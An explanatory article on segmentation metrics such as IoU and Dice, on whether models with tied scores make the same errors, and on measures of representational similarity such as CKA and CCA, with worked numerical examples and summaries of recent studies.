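# Does similar task accuracy imply similar internal representations? The case of image segmentation models

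## What do IoU, Dice and pixel accuracy measure, and when do two models tie?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, or to every voxel of a three-dimensional scan. The classes might be road, pedestrian and sky in a street photograph, or tumor and healthy tissue in a medical scan. Neural networks now do most of this work, and researchers rank them by comparing their output with reference masks, usually drawn by people. Three common scores for this comparison are intersection over union (IoU), the Dice coefficient and pixel accuracy.

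IoU, Dice and pixel accuracy evaluate only the finished mask, so two networks with equal scores may have relied on similar internal features or on quite different ones. Whether the features are similar matters when swapping one model for another, explaining a model's output or predicting how it will behave on unfamiliar images. The strength of a tie as evidence of similar features depends on what the scores measure and how close they must be to count as a tie.

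### Encoder, decoder and readout

The two main parts of most segmentation models are an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into grids of numbers that are coarser than the image but hold more information about each region. The decoder combines these grids and works back up towards full resolution. *Morphology-Decoupled Segmentation for Multiple Tunnel Defects Under Complex Environments* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tunnel-inspection model with a typical encoder, which produces four grids. Each location on the coarsest grid corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels in the image.

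The decoder produces a feature vector for each pixel, often a few dozen or a few hundred numbers long. The final layer, called the readout, turns that vector into class scores. It is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear rule at every pixel. The score for class c is w_c · f + b_c, where f is the pixel's feature vector and w_c and b_c are learned. The class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label.

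A layer's representation consists of the activations it produces for a given set of inputs. If a layer has d channels on a grid of h×w locations, n images give a table with n·h·w rows and d columns. A feature is a property of the input, such as "wet surface" or "edge of a road", that this table encodes, often as a direction in the d-dimensional space. Two models can have different grids and numbers of channels, and column 17 in one has no natural counterpart in the other.

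Two well-known segmentation models, U-Net and SegFormer, have very different architectures. U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox introduced in 2015 for biomedical images, is convolutional. Each layer combines small neighborhoods of pixels, and shortcut connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. SegFormer, which Enze Xie and colleagues published in 2021, has a small decoder and a transformer encoder, in which attention lets distant parts of the image influence each other.

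Models with such architectural differences often score nearly the same. *LUMA* (Nauen, Billimoria and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same lightweight segmentation head to 20 transformer backbones (the pretrained networks that serve as encoders) and trained them all with one recipe. Most of the accuracy differences between architectures disappeared, except for a few backbones that handled high resolution poorly.

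### Three ways to count pixels

Take a single class, the object, and treat everything else as background. A true positive (TP) is an object pixel that the model labels as object. A false positive (FP) is a background pixel that it labels as object, a false negative (FN) is an object pixel that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a background pixel that it leaves as background. The scores are then:

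IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dice = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Pixel accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

IoU is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true masks, divided by the number in at least one of them. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels, divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. Pixel accuracy is the fraction of all pixels that the model classifies correctly. With several classes, researchers usually compute IoU for each class and report the mean, written mIoU.

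IoU and Dice are closely related. Write U for TP + FP + FN. The denominator of Dice is then TP + U, and dividing top and bottom by U gives

Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

For a single mask, Dice can be calculated from IoU and rises whenever IoU rises, so the two scores rank any two masks in the same order. Dice is the higher number whenever the scores are between 0 and 1; an IoU of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a Dice of 0.667. The choice between them is largely a matter of habit. Computer-vision researchers mostly report IoU, while medical-imaging researchers almost always report Dice. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) found Dice in 95% of the segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023, the main medical-imaging conference.

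A score's name can be wrong, so it helps to check the formula. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) describes a 2018 cell-segmentation competition whose organizers published the formula for IoU under the name "precision", a mistake that influential later papers copied.

### One score, many masks

If a model misses 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel object in a 100×100 image and wrongly marks 100 background pixels as part of the object, it has 900 true positives, 100 false positives, 100 false negatives and 8,900 true negatives. Its IoU is 900/1,100, or 0.818, its Dice score is 1,800/2,000, or 0.900, and its pixel accuracy is 9,800/10,000, or 98%.

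For a 1,000-pixel object in a 10,000-pixel image, an accuracy of 98% means 200 errors, and an IoU of 0.818 means that 100 of them are missed object pixels and 100 are background pixels wrongly labeled as object. Neither score constrains where these errors lie. There are about 6×10^139 ways to choose the 100 missed pixels from the 1,000 in the object and about 1.6×10^237 ways to choose the 100 false ones from the 9,000 in the background, so roughly 10^377 different masks have exactly these scores.

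Nearly all of those masks are speckle that no trained network would produce, but plausible masks can also differ a good deal. Suppose the object is a crack 10 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. One model draws the whole crack one pixel to the side, so it misses a strip of 100 pixels and adds another strip of 100. A second model puts the crack in the right place but leaves a gap 10 pixels long in it and marks a 10×10 stain elsewhere as a crack. Both masks have an IoU of 0.818, a Dice score of 0.900 and a pixel accuracy of 98%. An engineer checking whether the crack was continuous would get the right answer only from the first mask.

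Ren and colleagues use this sideways shift to show how heavily IoU penalizes small errors on thin objects. For a crack of width w and a shift of δ pixels, IoU is (w − δ)/(w + δ), so a one-pixel shift lowers IoU to 0.818 for a 10-pixel crack and to 0.5 for a 3-pixel crack. The gap is a different kind of error. In *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation Evaluation for Explainability and Model Selection*, Zhang, Mehta and Caspi (2021) show a bus that a model has split into three regions and three groups of people that a model has merged into one, both with good IoU. They point out that IoU, Dice and pixel accuracy all miss such errors because they count each pixel separately. They were mapping sidewalks for people with disabilities, where a break in the path matters more than a ragged edge.

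### Background, and the choice of average

Pixel accuracy counts true negatives, which IoU and Dice leave out. If the same object and the same 200 errors were in an image of 1,000×1,000 pixels, IoU and Dice would not change, but accuracy would rise to 99.98%. In the original small image, a model that labels every pixel as background has 90% accuracy even though it misses the object entirely.

Real data can be more imbalanced than this. In the tunnel images of Ren and colleagues, cracks make up about a quarter of the annotated defects but only 0.36% of the defect pixels, so a model could miss every crack and lose almost no accuracy. Accuracy also changes with the mix of classes in the test set, so *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends measures that don't depend on class frequency for comparisons across datasets. Dice can also mislead if the background counts as a class. In an example from *Common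 Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a near-perfect background score raises the mean to 0.7 and hides much lower scores for the objects.

Averaging over images also breaks the fixed relation between IoU and Dice. Suppose one model has IoUs of 0.5 and 1.0 on two images, and another has 0.75 on both. Each has a mean IoU of 0.75. Converted image by image, the uneven model's Dice scores are 0.667 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.833, while the steady model scores 0.857 on both. The uneven model has the lower mean because Dice rises more slowly as IoU increases, so a below-average IoU on one image lowers mean Dice more than an equally above-average IoU on another raises it. If the uneven model's weaker image improves from 0.5 to 0.52, that model leads on mean IoU, 0.76 to 0.75, but still trails on mean Dice. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* notes that the two metrics typically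 produce the same ranking. This is consistent with the example, since the ranking can reverse only when the models' scores are already close, as they are for tied models.

IoU also depends on when the averaging happens. Dataset-level IoU adds up the intersections and unions across all images and then divides, while image-level IoU is computed for each image and then averaged. Suppose a large object in one image has an intersection of 9,000 pixels and a union of 10,000, and a small object in another has an intersection of 10 and a union of 100. Dataset-level IoU is then 9,010/10,100, or about 0.89, while image-level IoU is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5. *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) treats when averaging happens as part of the metric's definition, since changing it can change rankings as well as scores.

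Pooling favors large objects. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, illustrate this with street scenes in which the side mirror of a nearby car covers about 2,000 pixels and an entire distant car about 1,000. Image-level averaging reduces the bias but needs a rule for classes that are absent from an image. In multi-class images, Wang and colleagues skip any class missing from the true mask, even if the model predicts it. Dai and Li (2022), in *RankSEG*, skip a class only if it is missing from both the true and predicted masks, so predicting an absent class lowers the average. The same masks can therefore get different image-level scores depending on the rule.

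Wang and colleagues trained 15 models on a range of datasets and found that dataset-level and image-level averages ranked them in nearly the same order. The rankings changed more when only the worst images counted. A U-Net fell several places on the worst 5% of images for each class, and a SegFormer beat the usual overall leader on many worst-case scores. On the PASCAL Context dataset, image-level mIoU ranged from 46% to 60%, but every model scored zero on the worst 1%.

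### How close is a tie?

Two models tie when their scores differ by no more than a stated margin. The margin has to allow for noise from at least two sources, training and the choice of test images.

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, so retraining a model with a new seed gives a slightly different score. Nauen and colleagues retrained a sample of their models with three seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 0.49 points of mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, and 0.11 points on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run, so two runs of an identical setup differ by more than 1.4 points on ADE20K, or 0.3 on Cityscapes, about one time in 20.

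By that measure, the paper's main comparison is a tie on ADE20K, where the new head scored 58.6 and an established alternative scored 58.4. On Cityscapes, the scores were 84.6 and 84.2, a gap slightly larger than the noise.

Margins for calling a tie don't transfer well from one setting to another. In *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026), three seeds of one model ranged from 57.97 to 59.67 mIoU. In *Rethinking Cross-Sensor Domain Adaptation for Bridge Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which used 3D scans of bridges, the spread between seeds varied with the sensor. Three seeds scored 62.98, 62.63 and 62.20 on data like the training set, but 53.35, 53.14 and 50.00 on data from another sensor. Repeated evaluations of a single trained model also varied, with a standard deviation of about half a point on the second sensor's data, because the evaluation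 sampled parts of each scan at random.

The other source of noise is the test set, which is one sample of many possible images. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, but medical papers rarely include one. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023 and found that only one reported confidence intervals. They reconstructed the intervals for 77 papers that gave enough detail. The median interval for mean Dice was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap of 0.01 between the best method and the runner-up. In 65% of those 77 papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the best method's interval.

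Larger test sets narrow the confidence interval, but slowly. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of many sizes from the results of 19 models on 12 medical segmentation tasks. A typical case needed about 50 images for an interval 0.1 wide and about 250 for one 0.05 wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, an interval 0.01 wide would take roughly 6,000. Each of these figures applies to a single trained model and excludes the variation from retraining with a different seed.

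When two models are tested on the same images, the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than these intervals suggest, because a hard image tends to lower both scores and part of the noise cancels. If per-image Dice has standard deviation σ for both models and their scores have correlation ρ, the average difference over n images has a standard error of σ·√(2(1 − ρ)/n). With σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and 62 images, the median test set size in the MICCAI papers, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.016, compared with ±0.035 if the scores were uncorrelated.

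Even after accounting for this correlation, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) found that in 53% of segmentation papers, the winning method had a more than 5% chance of not really being better. In a quarter of papers, that chance exceeded 30%. Supporting a Dice gain of 0.01 would take a test set about ten times the usual size.

Many published wins may thus be ties. But a gap too small to detect isn't necessarily a tie, since with only 25 test images a real difference can go undetected as easily as a false one can appear. To support a tie, the whole interval for the difference has to fit inside a margin chosen beforehand, as in formal equivalence testing. If the two models in the calculation above had identical mean scores, an interval of ±0.016 would support a tie at a margin of 0.02 Dice but not at 0.01.

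### Five levels of sameness

An equal score is the weakest of five senses in which two segmentation models can be the same.

| Level | What has to match | Where it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score | The benchmark score, within a stated margin | One metric on one test set |
| Same predictions | The label of each pixel, right or wrong | One set of images |
| Functional equivalence | The output | Every possible input |
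| Similar representation | The activations of chosen layers, apart from differences that the similarity measure ignores | One set of images |
| Same mechanism | The internal steps that produce the output | Under interventions, which change or remove parts of the network |

Functionally equivalent models make the same predictions on any set of images, and models with the same predictions have equal scores. Neither implication holds in reverse. The two crack masks differ but have equal scores, and researchers have to measure how often real models share their errors. Models that make the same predictions on a benchmark may still differ on other images, because a benchmark covers only a few thousand of the about 10^1,900,000 possible color images of 512×512 pixels with 256 levels per channel.

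Similar representation isn't part of that chain. Two models can even have identical representations and different scores, because scores also depend on the rule that turns probabilities into a mask. The usual rule gives each pixel its most probable class, but Dai and Li proved that this does not always produce the mask with the highest expected Dice. For a given object, that mask contains the most probable pixels, up to a number that varies from image to image. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) applies a fast version of this idea to already trained networks. Over ten seeds of one architecture, it raised image-level mIoU on ADE20K from 56.88 to 57.67, with a gain in every run. Each comparison used the same network and activations and changed only the final step from probabilities to mask, so the gain did not come from different features.

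Sameness of mechanism is the hardest to establish. A U-Net and a SegFormer might both encode "thin dark line" somewhere in their layers, and a similarity measure might detect this. But if deleting that feature removes the cracks from the U-Net's mask and leaves the SegFormer's mask unchanged, only the U-Net depends on the feature to find cracks, even though both networks encode it.

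## Do models with equal scores make the same errors?

Two models with equal Dice scores can agree less with each other than with the reference mask. For example, if each model misses 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel object and falsely marks 100 pixels outside it, each has a Dice of 0.900. If they have no errors in common, each finds the 100 object pixels that the other misses, and both find the remaining 800. Each mask contains 1,000 pixels, so their Dice with each other is 2·800/2,000, or 0.800, and their IoU is 800/1,200, or 0.667.

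Two models with equal Dice scores can make the same errors, entirely different errors, or some mix of the two, although a high score narrows the range. If their errors are exactly the same, their masks are identical. When each mask has as many pixels as the object, two models that each score a Dice of D must have a Dice of at least 2D − 1 with each other. That minimum is 0.4 for models that score 0.7 and 0.9 for models that score 0.95. Accurate models therefore agree on most pixels because both are mostly right, so comparing their errors is more informative than comparing their whole masks.

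### Measuring shared errors

Per-case Dice correlation is the Pearson correlation between two models' Dice scores across the test images. It is close to 1 if the models do well on the same images and badly on the same images, even if their errors are in different parts of each image.

Error-mask overlap measures how much two models' errors coincide, using the Dice coefficient between the sets of pixels each model gets wrong. The overlap is 0 in the example above. If the same errors fell at random in a 10,000-pixel image, the models would share about 11 of their 200 wrong pixels, for an overlap of 0.06.

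Error consistency measures how often two models pass or fail the same test cases, corrected for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people. For segmentation it needs a threshold, such as counting any image with a Dice below 0.6 as a failure. If p_o is the share of images on which both models pass or both fail, and p_e is the share expected if their failures were independent, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

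κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 100 images. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be p_e = 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82. If they share five failures, they agree on 90 images, but κ is only 0.44. If they share none, they still agree on 80 images, and κ is −0.11. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people.

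*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa cannot be high when two models' accuracies differ substantially, and that it is undefined when neither model makes an error. The first problem mostly doesn't affect models with tied mean scores, provided their failure rates are just as close.

### Eleven encoders on five medical tasks

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied all three measures to medical segmentation in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, using an audit called CoFailMed. They froze 11 public pretrained encoders, including several vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks, so that their features could not change. They then trained a 1×1 readout on each encoder four times, with a different seed each time. The tasks were to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, the left ventricle in heart MRI, tumors in brain MRI, and the optic cup and disc in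 photographs of the retina. The test sets ranged from 95 retinal photographs to 3,365 brain slices.

This design suits the question because the models all have the same kind of linear readout and differ mainly in their features. The table gives the mean per-case Dice correlation for three kinds of pairs. A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights. The "shared" column also includes pairs of DINOv2-B and DINOv2-S, two sizes of one encoder that were released together and trained using the same larger model.

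| Task | Shared checkpoint or release | All other pairs | ViTs with different pretraining | Effective size of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 0.940 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 1.56 |
| Left ventricle | 0.955 | 0.638 | 0.779 | 1.65 |
| Brain tumor | 0.927 | 0.587 | 0.709 | 1.83 |
| Optic cup | 0.867 | 0.310 | 0.358 | 2.42 |
| Optic disc | 0.870 | 0.230 | 0.242 | 2.92 |

Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in error masks on the four tasks where they measured overlap. The overlap averaged 0.84 to 0.86 for models that shared an encoder and 0.40 to 0.50 for models with different encoders. Even models with different encoders had far more wrong pixels in common than randomly scattered errors would produce.

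Some of the gap has little to do with what the features encode. The convolutional encoders in the study produce a 7×7 grid for each image, while most of the transformers produce 14×14 or 16×16, so their masks differ in how much detail they can show. High correlations between seeds of the same checkpoint are also expected, because training the readout on frozen features amounts to logistic regression, which has no separate local optima where different seeds could end up.

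The comparison among ViTs, which removes much of the difference in grids, covers five encoders of about the same size and architecture but with different pretraining. Correlations between encoders ranged from 0.242 to 0.779, while those between readouts on the same encoder were at least 0.960. On the optic disc, where all five encoders had a mean Dice between 0.869 and 0.933, how hard an image was for one encoder was almost unrelated to how hard it was for another.

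Choi and colleagues found a similar result when they trained two convolutional architectures, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, from scratch with eight seeds each. On the left ventricle, the correlation was 0.909 between seeds of the same architecture and 0.776 between architectures. On the optic cup, the correlations were 0.840 and 0.523.

### Pairs that really tie

CoFailMed did not match models by score. It dropped encoders whose mean Dice was below 0.30, but the rest ranged from 0.356 to 0.729 on polyps. A strong model and a weak one might fail on different images just because one is better. To allow for this, Choi and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for each pair's average score, the difference between the two scores, and how much the scores varied across images. Sharing a checkpoint or release still added between 0.15 (polyps) and 0.57 (optic disc) to a pair's correlation.

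DINOv2-B and DINOv2-S allow a more direct check because their mean Dice on polyps is the same to three decimals, 0.729. The paper doesn't report a correlation for this pair alone, but the group averages with and without it imply about 0.79, compared with an average of about 0.98 for two readouts on one encoder. The pair's error masks overlap at 0.619, compared with 0.896 for the readouts.

The two encoders nearly tie on the optic disc as well, at 0.920 and 0.911. The implied correlation there is about 0.47, and the error overlap is 0.562. Both encoders produce a 16×16 grid and have the same kind of readout, so most of the difference in their errors probably comes from their features.

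These two encoders are also closely related, so other pairs with equal scores may differ more in their errors. For example, CLIP-L/14 and DeiT-B, which have unrelated pretraining, score 0.682 and 0.681 on polyps. Choi and colleagues released per-image scores, so anyone could compute the correlation for that pair.

### Equal scores, different kinds of error

Models with equal scores can differ in the type of error they make as well as its location. *What's Outside the Intersection?* (Bernhard, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) sorts every wrong pixel into three types. A boundary error lies close to an edge that the model found but drew imprecisely. An extent error belongs to an object that the model recognized but made much too large or too small. A segment error belongs to a region that the model missed entirely or predicted where none exists. Each type's share of the union is the amount by which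 it lowers IoU, so IoU and the three shares add up to 100%.

The comparison used ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. In two pairs of models, the mIoU scores differ by only 0.3 points, well within the 1.4 points by which two runs of the same setup can differ on that dataset.

| Model (encoder) | mIoU | Boundary | Extent | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETR (ViT-L) | 48.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 | 26.6 |
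| Mask2Former (ResNet-101) | 48.6 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 34.5 |
| Mask2Former (Swin-L) | 56.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 28.5 |
| UPerNet (BEiT-L) | 56.3 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 23.6 |

SETR classifies regions more reliably, and Mask2Former outlines them better. Bernhard and colleagues then combined the two, using SETR only to identify which classes an image contained and Mask2Former to draw the masks for those classes. This raised mIoU from 48.6 to 50.1. Reversing the roles gave 48.0, lower than either model alone.

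The output stage, rather than the encoder's features, may explain much of this difference. SETR classifies each pixel separately, while Mask2Former proposes whole masks and assigns each one a class. Bernhard and colleagues found the same pattern of clean outlines but many misclassified regions in other models that classify whole masks.

### Are shared errors just hard images?

Some images are so blurred, cluttered or ambiguous that almost any model segments them badly. Two networks with nothing in common internally would both fail on these images, so a correlation between their per-image scores would reflect the difficulty of the images more than any similarity between the networks.

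CoFailMed controls for image difficulty. Choi and colleagues divided the encoders into eight families and used four families at a time as a reference panel, taking the panel's average Dice on each image as a measure of how easy that image was. They then removed the part of each remaining model's scores that this measure could predict and correlated what was left. They repeated this for all 70 possible panels.

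The gap between related and unrelated pairs grew on every task and was positive for all 70 panels. It rose from 0.27 to 0.68 on polyps and from 0.66 to 0.73 on the optic disc. If difficulty explained all the shared errors, the gap should have disappeared. Readouts on the same features thus share errors that general difficulty does not explain.

The same numbers partly support the objection, though. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 0.68 on polyps means that unrelated pairs had an average correlation of at most 0.32 after the adjustment for difficulty, down from about 0.67. Much of the agreement between different encoders on that task therefore came from hard images and is not evidence of similar features.

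Flawed reference masks could also make models appear to share errors. For the retinal images, Choi and colleagues had outlines from six human raters, and the gap between related and unrelated pairs remained whichever rater they used as the reference.

### How much models fail together

Different features do not make failures independent. Choi and colleagues expressed this as an effective size, the number of independent models whose average failure rate would vary as much from image to image as that of the real group. For M models whose failures have an average correlation of ρ, it is

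M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

An image counted as a failure if its Dice score was in roughly the lowest third for the task. On polyps, failures in different encoders had a correlation of about 0.53, so four encoders were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This effective size, averaged across the five tasks, ranged from 1.56 to 2.92 (last column of the first table). Groups made up of the best models from four different families still had an effective size below 2 in 65% of cases, over seven tasks and 1,400 random splits of the data.

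Further training often made the models' failures more alike. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders along with the readouts, the correlation between different encoders on the optic cup rose from 0.310 to 0.581 or 0.657, depending on the learning rate, and the effective size of four models fell from 2.42 to 1.75 or 1.65. But on polyps, the correlation fell slightly, and the effective size changed by no more than the noise.

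They also replaced the 1×1 readout with a larger decoder that drew on several layers, keeping the encoders frozen. The correlation between different encoders rose on all four tasks they tried, from 0.638 to 0.824 on the left ventricle and from 0.230 to 0.559 on the optic disc. Some of the disagreement under the simple readout must have come from how little it could extract from one coarse layer, so the encoders may have shared more usable information than those errors suggested.

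Complete, well-tuned systems agreed even more. Choi and colleagues trained ten models with nnU-Net, a widely used medical pipeline that configures itself for each dataset. The models differed in their random initialization and in which part of the training data they left out. On the optic cup, their mean Dice was 0.863, and the correlation between models with different training data was 0.758. Five of them were equivalent to only 1.26 independent models. In abdominal CT scans, two released systems, MRSegmentator and TotalSegmentator, had a correlation of 0.976. But both belong to the nnU-Net family, and TotalSegmentator helped produce some of MRSegmentator's training labels.

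### Searching for disagreement

A benchmark may contain few images on which models with equal scores disagree. To find such images, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, collected more than 100,000 unlabeled photographs from the web and ran ten models on them. The models dated from 2015 to 2019 and were all trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes. For each pair of models and each class, the researchers picked the image on which the two models' masks had the lowest mIoU with each other, within limits on the size of the object. Seven people then labeled the resulting 833 different images by hand.

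The search needs no labels because it compares the models only with each other. Labels are used afterwards to check which model was right, and usually neither was. All ten models had scored above 0.6 on PASCAL VOC, but about 85% of their scores on the selected images were below 0.6. Even models that were not used to select an image tended to do badly on it.

When both models fail, their wrong masks can barely overlap. Error consistency still counts this as agreement, because both models failed, but a comparison of the masks shows strong disagreement.

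The competition also separated models with nearly equal benchmark scores. Yan and colleagues ranked the models by how far they outscored their rivals on images chosen to expose the rivals' failures. Two models with benchmark scores of 0.827 and 0.824 came fourth and second, and two with scores of 0.857 and 0.854 came sixth and eighth. Because the method picks the most extreme images out of 100,000, it shows that models with nearly equal scores can disagree sharply, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

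### Six models of the same anatomy

Disagreement can also arise on ordinary data. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy et al., 2026) ran six open-source anatomy models on 18 chest CT scans from four patients. The scans had no reference masks, so there were no accuracy scores to compare. For each structure, the study computed the Dice score between each model's mask and the voxels that every model had labeled as that structure.

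Agreement was above 0.95 in every case for the lungs, but ranged from 0 to 0.95 for the vertebrae. The low figures make the disagreement look more widespread than it was, because the consensus includes only voxels on which all the models agree. If one model misnumbers a vertebra, the consensus can shrink almost to nothing, and every model then gets a low score.

Giebeler and colleagues inspected the masks and traced the vertebra errors to four models: two versions of TotalSegmentator, Auto3DSeg and MultiTalent. All four were trained on the TotalSegmentator dataset, which contains some faulty vertebra labels. They had problems with the same structures but did not make the same errors. On one patient's eighth thoracic vertebra, three of them included parts of neighboring vertebrae, while the newer version of TotalSegmentator merged several vertebrae into one. The other two models, MOOSE and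 CADS, agreed with their joint consensus at a Dice above 0.90 for every vertebra.

For the heart, agreement among the four models that outline it as a single structure was only 0.75 to 0.90, because they defined it differently. CADS drew a compact heart, while the others included the large vessels next to it. Without CADS, agreement rose above 0.95. This kind of gap reflects the labels a model learned from, and it could appear between two networks with nearly the same features.

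### From errors to features

Two networks with identical features, readouts and decision rules produce identical masks. If their masks differ, at least one of those three must differ, but the masks alone are not enough to determine which.

In CoFailMed, when Choi and colleagues retrained the readout on exactly the same features, the error masks overlapped at 0.90 to 0.93 rather than 1. This gives some idea of how much disagreement the readout can cause by itself, so an overlap in that range is no evidence that the features differ. The figures of 0.619 and 0.562 for the two DINOv2 encoders are much lower. Since the grid and type of readout were held fixed, they are good evidence that the features differ in ways that affect the mask.

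Agreement between models is harder to interpret. It often suggests that a mask is right, since there are far more wrong masks than right ones. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) used disagreement among five models, each trained on a different portion of the data, to detect failed segmentations of CT and MRI scans. The models disagreed more on a failed segmentation than on an acceptable one 92% to 94% of the time.

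But models can also agree on a wrong segmentation. In one case from *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026), two independently trained models produced masks with a Dice of 0.793 against each other but only 0.467 against the true outline. Both models may have responded to the same misleading patch of tissue, or each may have relied on a different cue that happened to lead to a similar outline, and the masks would look the same in either case.

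## How is the similarity of two internal representations measured?

Researchers can compare features more directly by running both models on the same images and recording the activations of one layer from each. This gives two tables, X and Y. Each row is a sample, such as a pixel or a whole image, and is the same sample in both tables, while the columns are each model's own channels. A similarity measure turns the two tables into a single number.

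### Which differences should a measure ignore?

The tables can't be compared column by column because channels have no fixed order. Swapping two channels of a layer, along with the next layer's corresponding weights, leaves the output unchanged. A feature such as "wet surface" may also be represented by one channel in one model and by a combination of 30 channels in another.

Every measure therefore ignores some transformations of a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones. A permutation reorders the channels. A rotation, possibly with a reflection, mixes channels but keeps all distances and angles between samples, and permutations are a special case. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squash others, as long as it flattens none completely.

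A similarity measure can be designed to ignore every invertible linear map of the features, on the grounds that the next linear layer could undo it. If a segmentation model's feature vectors change from f to Af, a readout with weights w_c·A⁻¹ gives the same class scores as before. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a measure should not ignore all such maps, because they affect training and because a measure that ignores them becomes meaningless when a layer has more channels than there are samples.

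### Four measures

In the formulas below, each channel has a mean of zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, measures whether samples that are alike in one model are also alike in the other. The first step is to form K = XXᵀ, whose entry K_ij is the dot product of samples i and j in the first model, and L = YYᵀ for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L when each is read as one long list of numbers. For the linear version, this works out to

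CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1. The formula needs only channel-by-channel matrices, which helps when a million pixels serve as the samples.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts with a choice of weights a and b that make the combinations Xa and Yb correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb).

The next pair of weights maximizes the correlation again, but its combinations must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller table has dimensions, and the usual score is the average of the ρ values. To compute them, one finds an orthonormal basis for the columns of each table, Q_X and Q_Y, and takes the singular values of Q_Xᵀ·Q_Y. Two common variants give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA first keeps only the largest principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance,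 and PWCCA weights each ρ by how much its combination contributes to one of the original tables.

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one table as close as possible to the other:

D = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*),

where ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values. If one table has fewer columns, columns of zeros make up the difference. When both tables have a norm of 1, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to √2.

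Nearest-neighbor overlap uses only local structure. Each sample has a set of k nearest neighbors in X and another in Y. The number of samples in both sets divided by the number in at least one is the Jaccard similarity, which has the same form as IoU. If k is 10 and the two sets share five samples, the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. The final score is the average over all samples.

### Four pixels, different answers

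Suppose model A has a single channel, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four pixels, and its readout labels the positive pixels as object. Model B has the same channel plus a second one, with values c, −c, c and −c, that its readout ignores. The two models produce the same mask for every value of c.

For CKA, XᵀY is (4, 0), XᵀX is 4, and YᵀY has 4 and 4c² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So

CKA = 16 / (4 · 4√(1 + c⁴)) = 1/√(1 + c⁴).

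The table gives the other measures for the same two models, with Procrustes distance computed after scaling both tables to a norm of 1.

| Measure | Unaffected by | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
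| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | No unique neighbor | 0 |

The canonical correlation stays at 1 because B contains everything A encodes, and A has only one dimension to match. CKA falls because a growing share of B's activity has no counterpart in A. The overlap changes abruptly. In A, the nearest neighbor of pixel 1 is pixel 2. In B, pixel 2 is 2c away from pixel 1 and pixel 3 is 2 away, so pixel 3 becomes the nearest neighbor once c exceeds 1.

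SVCCA can fail here in a different way, by discarding the channel that determines the mask. At c = 10, the second channel holds 99.01% of B's variance, so the usual 99% cutoff would keep only that channel. It is uncorrelated with A's, so the score would be 0.

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. A high CCA is good evidence that the same information is linearly available in both models, and a low CKA is good evidence that their activity mostly represents different things. Neither shows what B's extra channel encodes. To find that out, researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which express activations in terms of a few units that are easier to interpret.

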